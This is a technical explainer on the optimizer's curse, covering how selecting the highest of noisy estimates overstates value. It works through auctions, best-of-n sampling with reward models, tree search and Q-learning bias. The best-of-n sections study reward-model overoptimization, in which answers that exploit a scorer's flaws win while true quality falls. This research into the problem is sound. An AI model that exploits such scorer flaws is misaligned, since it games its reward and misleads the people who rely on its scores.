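# Shrinkage and safety margins when agents choose actions ranked by noisy value estimates

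## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate. It affects any person, firm or program that scores several options with some error and picks the one with the top score. A company that funds the most profitable-looking of ten projects will on average earn less than the forecast for that project. The same applies to a laboratory that keeps the best-scoring of twenty models, and to a program that writes sixteen answers to a question and returns the one a checker rates highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and traced it to the act of selection. Even when the estimate for each option is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

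Suppose an agent compares N options. Each option has a true value, which is what it would deliver on average if the agent chose it. Smith and Winkler, in pages reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), think of it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The agent has only an estimate, or score, which equals the true value plus an error. Assume the errors are unbiased, so that if the agent scored the same option many times, the scores would average out to its true value. The agent picks the option with the highest score. The overestimation is that score minus the chosen option's true value, averaged over many decisions.

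The proof that overestimation cannot be negative takes a few lines. Call the option with the highest true value the best option. The top score is at least as high as the best option's score, simply because it is the top one. The best option's score averages to its true value, because its errors average to zero. So the top score must average at least the true value of the best option, and the option the agent actually picked cannot be worth more than that. Ben-Haim writes it as a chain of inequalities:

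score of chosen − value of chosen ≥ score of chosen − value of best ≥ score of best − value of best

The right-hand end averages to zero, so the left-hand end averages to zero or more. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reach the same result in *Valuing Winners* using Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. The errors don't have to be bell-shaped, equally large across options, or independent. The overestimation disappears only if the best option always gets the highest estimate, which noisy estimates rarely guarantee.

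### Three equally good options

In Smith and Winkler's opening example, three options each have a true value of exactly zero, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each score averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because it falls below zero only when all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. An agent that picks the option with the highest score therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

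The average shortfall grows in proportion to the noise. If the errors had a standard deviation of $10,000, the option with the highest estimate would fall short of that estimate by about $8,500 on average. The shortfall also grows with the number of options, quickly at first and then more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, gives a figure of around 2 for thirty.

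These numbers are values of m_N, the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all N draws fall below some point x is the chance for a single draw, Φ(x), raised to the power N. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

m_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the density of a single draw. The integral has no simple closed form for most N, but a computer evaluates it at once. For 16 options m_N is 1.77.

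Errors that all the options share cause less overestimation than independent errors. Smith and Winkler take two options of equal true value, whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the top score is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the top score is too low as often as it is too high, so there is no overestimation on average. An oil company comparing several ways of developing one field is somewhere in between, since a wrong guess about the amount of oil moves the estimates for all the plans in the same direction. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions cause more overestimation than independent ones.

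### Options of unequal value

Equally good options are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect scores would be tied. Smith and Winkler therefore spread the three true values out, to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and kept the noise at 1. The numbers they first published for this were wrong, and they corrected them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a consultant, Tim Nieman, questioned the originals. A selection of the corrected numbers follows.

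| Separation Δ | Overestimation | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The overestimation shrinks, though slowly, as the options' true values get further apart. The best option then usually wins regardless of its error, and the score of an option that always wins regardless of its error is unbiased. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the agent picks the best one almost three times in four but still overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When they are two standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.21.

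### Reliability and the general formula

An agent facing a real decision does not know how far apart its options are. What it may know, from experience with similar options, is how much true values usually vary. So let the true values themselves be draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ (the prior), and let the errors be independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and the share of that variance that comes from true value is the reliability:

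reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

It runs from 0, when the scores are pure noise, to 1, when they are exact.

If true values and errors are normally distributed, an option with score s has an expected true value (the posterior mean) of μ + reliability × (s − μ). The score therefore overshoots the true value by (1 − reliability) × (s − μ) on average, which is zero when s equals μ and grows as s rises above μ.

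The highest score can be too high on average even if every score is unbiased. "Unbiased" means that options with a given true value have scores that average to that value. But the agent sees only the scores, so it needs the average true value of options with a given score, which can differ from that score.

The last step is to apply this to the winner. Once the agent knows an option's score, learning that the score was also the highest tells it nothing further about the option's true value, because the other options and their errors are independent of this one. The same overshoot formula thus holds at the top. The top score lies on average m_N standard deviations of the scores above μ, which gives the formula that Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives:

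overestimation = (1 − reliability) × (standard deviation of scores) × m_N

Setting the reliability to zero brings back the equally good options, with overestimation of σ times m_N.

If the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise also has standard deviation 1, the scores have standard deviation √2, or 1.41, and the reliability is one half. With 16 options, the top score averages 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50, but the option behind it is worth only 1.25 on average, so the agent overestimates it by 1.25. If the true values had a standard deviation of 3 and the noise stayed at 1, the reliability would be 0.9 and the overestimation would drop to 0.56, although the top score would be far higher. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that examples with identical options make the problem look bigger than it usually is. The formula supports this, since for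 a given amount of noise the overestimation is smaller when the options' true values differ more.

### Overestimation is not regret

People use "the optimizer's curse" and "the winner's curse" loosely for several different gaps. Berman and colleagues, who study experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and rolls out the winner, keep them apart:

- The top score minus the true value of the option chosen. They call this the selective winner's curse; it is the overestimation defined above.
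- The top score minus the true value of the best option available. They call this the global winner's curse.
- The true value of the best option minus the true value of the one chosen. This is regret.

Adding the last two cancels the best option's true value, so in every single decision, and therefore on average,

overestimation = (top score − true value of best option) + regret

Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what this report calls overestimation. When both standard deviations are 1, the quantities are as follows.

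| Options | Top score | True value of chosen | True value of best | Overestimation | Top score minus best | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.34 | 0.95 |

The overestimation is easy to confuse with the amount by which the top score exceeds the best option's true value. In the example with three spread-out options, at a separation of 1.0, the overestimation is 0.54, made up of about 0.22 for that excess and about 0.32 of regret. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 as the whole disappointment. Smith and Winkler put this down to an error in their simulation model but do not say what the error was. Direct calculation of the top score minus the best option's true value matches the misprinted column to within about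 0.01, so the simulation may have subtracted the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's.

The distinction matters because a large overestimation can accompany a good choice. With three equally good options, the overestimation is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because no choice is wrong. In the table above, moving from 4 options to 16 raises both the overestimation and the value of the chosen option from 0.73 to 1.25, so the agent is better off even though its estimate is further from the truth. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, makes the same point about academic hiring: when a department interviews more candidates, its new professor will be better but also more likely to fall short of its expectations.

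The agent could not have chosen better with the scores it had, because when all the scores are equally noisy and the options come from the same population, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The regret of 0.52 comes from noise that hides the best option, and lowering every score by the same rule would not reduce it. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says that the decisions are sound but a naive estimate of what they will yield is too optimistic.

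That defence fails when some scores are noisier than others. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten labelled boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has an exact label. The other nine hold 45 each, but random errors make their labels range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, so the label was 15 too high. Of that 15, 10 is the amount by which the label exceeded the contents of the best box, and 5 is regret, the coins lost by not taking the best box. This regret was avoidable, because a person who knew how unreliable the nine labels were would have taken the sure 50.

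Overestimation also matters when the agent compares its top score with an alternative it did not rank. Suppose it could keep its current system, with a known value of 1.5, instead of adopting the highest-scoring of the 16 options. The top score of 2.50 suggests a gain of 1.0, but switching loses 0.25 on average. An agent that must decide whether to act at all therefore has to account for the overestimation, although one that only ranks its options can ignore it, at least when the noise is equal across them. Corrections also differ in which gap they reduce, and in Berman and colleagues' simulations no single method did best on every gap.

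### Auctions, regression to the mean and Goodhart's law

The idea first appeared in the oil business. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. Excluding the years before 1950, the leases had returned "something less than the local credit union". *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their hypothesis that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". Even if companies' estimates are right on average over all the tracts they bid on, their estimates for the tracts they win will tend to be too high.

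This is the winner's curse of auction theory, and the arithmetic is the same as for the equally good options. A tract is worth about the same to every bidder, so the bids differ mainly because the bidders' estimates differ. The winner can overpay even when bidders underestimate the value on average. Thaler describes 48 classroom auctions in which Bazerman and Samuelson sold jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8.00, to business students. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

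An auction, however, differs from a choice among options because many bidders judge one object, each sees only its own estimate, and the winner's loss depends on what it pays. More rivals give a bidder a reason to bid higher, in order to win, but also a reason to bid lower, because winning against more rivals is stronger evidence that its estimate was too high. An agent ranking its own options has no rivals and can see every score, so it can calculate the overestimation directly if it knows how reliable the scores are. Thaler notes that a winning bidder may lose money, or may make a profit that is smaller than its experts led it to expect. Only the second, milder disappointment applies to an agent choosing among options.

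In 1974, Brown applied the argument about auctions to a single firm. If a company funds a few of the many investment projects it considers, those few will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the whole set. In 1984, Harrison and March found that "postdecision surprise" in organizations tends towards disappointment when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Smith and Winkler named the effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006 and proposed a Bayesian remedy. Gelman, with Rogard and Lu, independently published a similar analysis of decision trees a year later.

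Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, took up Brown's line of work and explained the effect as regression to the mean. A project can look unusually profitable because it is, or because the error was positive, and positive errors are over-represented among high scores. A second, independent measurement would probably come out lower. This mechanism is right, but regression to the mean also works at the bottom of the ranking. With a reliability of one half, an option that scores −2.50 is worth −1.25 on average, so the rejects are better than they look. Firms seldom find this out, because they do not build the projects they reject. Choosing the top score turns this symmetrical effect into one-sided disappointment. The inequality at the start also holds for any fixed set of true values, whether or not they come from a population with a mean to regress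 to.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. It covers more than noise, including people gaming the measure and measures that track the goal only in ordinary conditions. Arbuzov identifies selection on noise as one form of the law, the regressional form, which is comparatively mild. In the example with both standard deviations at 1, the expected true value of the chosen option is half the top score however many options the agent compares, and it rises from 1.25 with 16 options to 2.29 with 1,000. Searching more options widens the gap between score and true value but does not lower the expected true value of the choice. Experiments with learned scoring models have found a worse pattern, in which the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Arbuzov points out that picking the maximum of scores with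 normal errors cannot produce that decline.

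## Best-of-n sampling: how the size and shape of scoring errors matter

Best-of-n sampling uses a noisy score to choose among a language model's answers. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second program scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method requires no retraining, and the model can write all n answers in parallel.

The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. People see two answers to a prompt and say which they prefer, and training fits a score r so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. It doesn't change which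 answer wins either, because that depends only on the order of the scores, but measuring overestimation requires first putting the scores on the same scale as true value.

### With normal errors, more sampling keeps helping

In the earlier example, where true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, extra options raised both the winner's true value and its overestimation. This continues however many answers the model writes. With 100,000 answers, the winner's score would average 6.20 and its true value 3.10.

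Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general reason. If the errors are normal with variance σ² and independent of true value, then the expected true value rises with the score at a rate of

(variance of true value among answers with that score) / σ²

A variance cannot be negative, so a higher score never means a lower expected true value, whatever the distribution of true values. In the example, the expected true value rises by half a unit for each unit of score, which matches the reliability of one half.

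Further gains require many more answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound that m_N is at most √(2 ln N), which grows slowly. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 adds 1.04 to the true value of the winner, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.81. With errors like these, overestimation is a reason to distrust the reported score, but it doesn't justify sampling less.

### When the very highest scores belong to bad answers

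More sampling does harm if the answers at the very top of the ranking are worse than those just below. Suppose 50% of a model's answers to a question are right and score 1, 49% are wrong and score 0, and 1% are wrong but score 2 because the reward model overrates them. Best-of-n then returns a right answer only if the N draws include at least one right answer and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

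| N | Average top score | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 74% |
| 6 | 1.04 | 93% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 85% |
| 64 | 1.47 | 53% |
| 256 | 1.92 | 8% |

In the table, the top score keeps rising as more answers are sampled, but accuracy peaks at six answers. The reward model still looks excellent on an ordinary test, where it scores a right answer above a wrong one in 98% of pairs. Accuracy falls because of a flaw so rare that a small sample seldom contains an answer that exploits it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only answers the sampled model would sometimes write anyway, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how often that model produces one and how many answers are drawn.

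Gui and colleagues turn this into a general test. Rank all the answers that a model might give to a prompt by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at rank u. The expected true value of the winner is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weight N u^(N−1) moves towards the top as N grows, and with 64 answers about half of it falls on the top 1%. If Q never falls, V never falls either. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V can do the same. Q has this shape in the example above, where it is 0 for the bottom 49% of answers, 1 for the next 50% and 0 for the last 1%.

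Whether Q starts to fall depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An extreme score can come from a good answer with a moderate error or a mediocre answer with a larger error.

- If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of size x is e^(x + ½) times as likely as one of size x + 1. That ratio grows without limit, so a more extreme score is ever stronger evidence of a good answer.
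- If errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, the ratio is the same at every size. Past some point a higher score adds no evidence, and the true value of the winner levels off.
- If errors have heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, the ratio approaches 1. The most extreme scores then say almost nothing about quality, and the winner ends up no better on average than a random answer.

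Gui and colleagues proved these results for bounded true values and errors independent of those values, then simulated them with up to 512 answers. Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails) produced a clear decline in every case. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512 answers, although the theory implies that it must eventually decline.

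Even normally distributed scoring errors can make best-of-n fail if their size depends on the quality of the answer. When the worst answers have the noisiest scores, they get most of the extreme scores, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one set of simulations, where true values had a standard deviation of 1, the winner's true value fell by as much as 1.94 from its peak. In one of the failing cases, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

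### Right answers against wrong ones

For tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds if the right answer scores higher. If each answer has a chance p of being right, a large sample of N answers contains about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones.

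Suppose the scores in each group are normal. The highest of n normal draws is roughly their mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Right answers start ahead if their mean is higher, but if the wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their maximum climbs faster. Ignoring p, which matters less and less as N grows, the two maxima meet at

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

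Suppose right answers' scores have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then n* is e^4.5, or about 90. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 2, n* would be about 3, and if it were 1.25, n* would be about 66 million. A small change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can therefore determine whether the danger is immediate or of no practical concern.

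Going from one answer to two improves accuracy if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. When N is very large, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers. Because these conditions differ, accuracy can follow four patterns as N grows.

| | Right answers have the stronger upper tail | Wrong answers have the stronger upper tail |
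|---|---|---|
| Right answers win most pairs | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Wrong answers win most pairs | Accuracy falls, then recovers | Accuracy falls throughout |

The argument also holds for scores that aren't normally distributed. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, sorts most continuous distributions into three classes: those with thin tails like the normal, those with power-law tails, and those with a ceiling. When n is large, the top-scoring answer usually comes from the group with the fatter tail if scores follow power laws, or from the group with more scores near the ceiling if both groups share one. A heavy tail in the scores of correct answers is therefore harmless or even useful.

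Even when the failure rate approaches zero as N grows, an imperfect scorer can make it fall slowly. A perfect checker fails only if all N answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^N and shrinks exponentially with N. If scores are normally distributed and the standard deviation for right answers is 1.2 times that for wrong ones, the failure rate eventually shrinks only as N^(−0.44), ignoring factors that change more slowly with N. Multiplying N by ten then cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 2.8.

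Yano and colleagues tested the account on 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 stored answers each. They scored the answers with six reward models. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the larger variance, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as n grows.

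Accuracy on that 71% of problems may start to fall only at sample sizes larger than people would use. With one Skywork reward model, accuracy averaged over all problems rose from 32.6% with 32 answers to 37.3% with 8,192, the largest sample reported, and was still climbing. The formula for n* explains how both results can be true, because the crossing point it gives varies widely. Using the paper's average figures for the RAMO reward model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the crossing comes at about 20 answers. Using the averages for another Skywork model on harder mathematics problems, it comes far beyond any number of answers that could be sampled, because the two standard deviations are almost equal.

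### A rule for stopping early

Nobody knows which answers are right at the time of choosing, so Yano and colleagues estimate the two groups' means and standard deviations by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. They treat the group with the higher mean as the right answers. Sampling stops once at least 32 answers have been drawn, the group with the lower mean has the larger standard deviation, and the estimated n* is no greater than the number drawn. The rule then returns the top-scoring answer so far. With a budget of 8,192 answers, the rule gave these results.

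| Reward model | Accuracy, all problems: plain / early stopping | Accuracy, problems where plain best-of-n declines: plain / early stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% / 37.3% | 3.7% / 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% / 37.6% | 17.9% / 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% / 39.4% | 4.9% / 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 34.3% / 35.0% | 5.7% / 11.6% | 32% |

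The rule's main benefit is that it saves computation. Accuracy on the declining problems roughly doubles in some rows, but users cannot identify those problems beforehand, and the rule recovers only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, always stopping at 32 answers would have kept accuracy on those problems at 15.8%.

One likely reason is that real scores often aren't normally distributed. For that same model, on one set of mathematics problems, the scores of right answers passed a statistical test for normality on 45% of problems, and those of wrong answers on 23%. The rule can also mistake the group of wrong answers for the group of right ones, though this risked harm in only 1.4% of cases.

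Gui and colleagues found fewer declines. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. Their curves average over prompts and end at small samples, so they may not show a decline on individual problems that appears only after thousands of draws. In a separate test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both question and answer. When one of them was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and was 6 percentage points lower by 256.

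### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the pattern of a rising score and falling quality widely known in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and scored the winners with the gold model. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

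They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from that of the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. That comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to raise the proxy score, the better fit was d (α − β ln d).

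Ordinary regression to the mean lowers α, while a more serious kind of error raises β. In the example with normal errors, the true value of the winner stays between 0.91 and 0.95 times d for every N from 4 to 1,000, so α is a little over 0.9 and β is close to zero. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the shortfall in α to noise, but they attribute most of β to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had smaller β.

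Later work has mostly extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest gold score best-of-n can reach grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used in training. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and ln M explained 99.0%. The data hardly distinguish these two forms, but both fit far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. Under their theory, the KL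 divergence should also grow with ln M, which for best-of-n means increasing N roughly in proportion to M.

### Is plain best-of-n the best possible rule?

If N can be tuned, best-of-n can use the N at which it performs best. Two theoretical papers that share an author disagree about whether another rule could then do better.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) judge a rule for choosing answers by the expected true value of the answer it returns, and compare it with an ideal policy. They measure the reward model's error by its average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, ε². The difficulty of matching the ideal also depends on coverage, C, which is large if the model seldom writes the answers that the ideal policy would give. In the worst case, every rule falls short of the ideal by at least ¼√(C ε²). For example, if the ideal policy returns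 only good answers that make up 1% of the model's output, C is 100, and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can lead to a shortfall of 0.25. Best-of-n can match the best achievable performance only under a strict form of coverage, which limits how much more often the ideal policy gives any single answer than the model does. Huang and colleagues show that under the weaker, average form, C, best-of-n can fall short of that performance even with a well-chosen n.

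Sriraman and Block's *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures performance by win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. It measures error by how often the reward model ranks two such answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

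The proofs are compatible. The worst cases in the earlier paper rest on rare answers of very high value. Missing those answers greatly lowers expected value but hardly changes the win rate, which ignores the size of each win. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find tuned best-of-n optimal. The papers disagree about which measure matters. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. That argument is fair for chatbots but weaker for an agent looking for the one plan in a thousand with very high value. Both papers agree that best-of-n fails if N is too large.

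### Weakening the selection

Several rules keep sampling but put less trust in the very top score. (The penalty for unusual answers in *From Curiosity to Caution* changes the scores instead, and is a kind of margin.)

**Soft best-of-n** picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β here sets how strongly the score counts. At β = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n. In the example with 1% overrated answers and a very large sample, the best β returns a right answer 78% of the time, while plain best-of-n almost always fails. Plain best-of-n with only six answers does better than the soft rule, which gives some probability to the plainly wrong answers. Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gold score under this weighting followed the same √(ln M) law as best-of-n and fit it equally well. Gui and colleagues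 tested capping N where held-out data showed poor quality at the top of the ranking, and found this competitive with a soft rule.

**Regularized selection** maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's ordinary distribution of answers. Huang and colleagues do this by accepting some draws and rejecting others, and prove that performance does not deteriorate as N grows. On GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their rule's accuracy did not fall. But Sriraman and Block note that in those experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better or needed fewer samples.

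**Quantilization** picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the answers. Sriraman and Block's version draws N answers and picks from the N/M with the highest scores (here M is a setting, not a number of comparisons). Plain best-of-n can return a given answer up to N times as often as the model would write it, so its exposure to overrated answers grows with every draw. Quantilization limits that multiple to about M. In the example, with a very large sample, a random choice from the top half is right 98% of the time, and one from the top tenth 90% of the time. The top hundredth contains only overrated answers, so M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block prove that their guarantee on the win rate does not weaken as N grows, but they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where that property isn't needed.

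Picking at random from the top tenth is safer, but it gives up value when errors are harmless. With normal errors and both standard deviations at 1, such a pick is worth 1.24 on average, however many answers the model writes. Plain best-of-n achieves about the same with 16 answers and nearly twice as much with 1,000.

**Majority of the Bests** (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) draws thousands of random subsets of size m, with replacement, from the N answers. It finds the top-scoring answer in each subset and returns the final answer that wins most often. m has to be much smaller than N, and √N works well. If m equalled N, the overall top scorer would appear in about 63% of the subsets and win all of those, so it would win the vote.

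In the example with 256 answers and subsets of 16, an overrated answer usually wins only a minority of the subsets. If the right answers all agree, they win the vote more than 99.9% of the time, while plain best-of-n picks a right answer 8% of the time.

The gains on real problems were smaller but fairly consistent. Rakhsha and colleagues tested 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model, and their method beat best-of-n in 25. The following accuracies are for one pairing of language model and reward model, with 128 answers per problem.

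| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Simple majority vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

The method works only for tasks with a definite final answer, because the vote counts matching answers and two essays never match exactly. Its smaller subsets hurt accuracy most when the language model is seldom right but the reward model is accurate, since a large sample is then the best way to find the rare right answer. Voting also makes a consistent mistake worse. If 5% of answers were overrated and all gave the same wrong result, they would win 56% of the subsets of 16, and that result would usually win the vote.

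## Tree search: taking the maximum again and again

Best-of-n compares finished answers once, while a tree search compares options at every step of a plan. The root of the tree is the current situation, each branch is a possible action, and each leaf is a situation where the program stops looking ahead and assigns a score. The program then passes values up the tree in a step called the backup. A node where the agent chooses gets the value of its best child. A node where chance determines the outcome gets the average of its children's values, weighted by their probabilities. A node where an opponent chooses gets the value of the child that is worst for the agent.

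### What each level does to the error

Suppose every node has three branches, every leaf has a true value of zero, and the leaf scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The root's true value is then also zero, whatever the rules at the levels below it. The average estimate of the root's value is as follows.

| Rules, from the leaves upward | Average estimate at the root |
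|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.85 |
| Maximum, maximum | 1.49 |
| Maximum, maximum, maximum | 2.00 |
| Average, then maximum | 0.49 |
| Maximum, then average | 0.85 |
| Minimum, then maximum | −0.22 |

The first three rows are m_N for 3, 9 and 27 options, because the maximum of several maxima is the maximum over all the leaves. A tree with four branches at each of two levels has 16 leaves. If their true values also vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the root estimate averages 2.50 and the true value of the leaf it comes from averages 1.25, the same as when the agent chooses directly among 16 options.

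The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth, but m_N is at most √(2 ln N), so the overestimation in this example grows no faster than the square root of the depth. If every step has its own noisy reward and the program adds the rewards along each path, the overestimation grows faster, roughly in proportion to depth. In very deep trees with three branches at each node, it approaches √(2 ln 3), or about 1.5, per level.

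Averaging adds no bias of its own. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026), a paper on programs that operate software through its graphical interface, proves as a lemma that the backed-up value is unbiased if the estimate for each child is unbiased. But averaging doesn't remove existing bias, so the order of the levels matters. Averaging three leaves before taking the maximum cuts the noise by a factor of √3, so the maximum adds less bias, whereas averaging three maxima leaves their full bias of 0.85.

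Taking the minimum at an opponent's move tends to select negative errors, just as taking the maximum at the agent's move tends to select positive ones. The two biases partly cancel. In the two-level example, the level next to the leaves has the larger effect, so the net bias is −0.22 if the opponent moves last and +0.22 if the agent does.

Overestimation can change the agent's choice at the root only if some branches are more biased than others, which is usually the case. Suppose the agent can take a sure option worth 1 or enter a tree in which every leaf is worth zero and every level takes a maximum. It enters the worthless tree 40% of the time if the tree has one level, 79% if it has two, and 99% if it has three. Here the overestimation causes regret, and looking further ahead increases it.

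### Q-learning and the worthless branch

The same thing can happen to an agent that never draws a tree. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step the agent sees a reward r and a new situation s′, and updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

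Here α is the step size, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates causes what reinforcement learning researchers call maximization bias.

*Maxmin Q-Learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example adapted from a textbook. In the starting situation, going right ends the game with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to a second situation with eight actions, each of which ends the game with a random reward between −1.1 and 0.9. Going left is worth −0.1 on average, so the agent should go right. But after one try of each of the eight actions, the highest reward seen averages 0.68, which makes going left look much better. An agent that kept plain averages would need about 70 tries of each action before the highest average typically fell below zero.

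With a table of values and enough visits to every action, Q-learning converges to the right values. The bias is a problem while data are scarce, or when a neural network replaces the table and its errors never quite disappear. With a neural network, the bias can compound. Suppose fresh errors cause the same overestimation c at every maximum. The total bias B then satisfies B = γ(B + c), so B = γc / (1 − γ), which is 19c when γ = 0.95.

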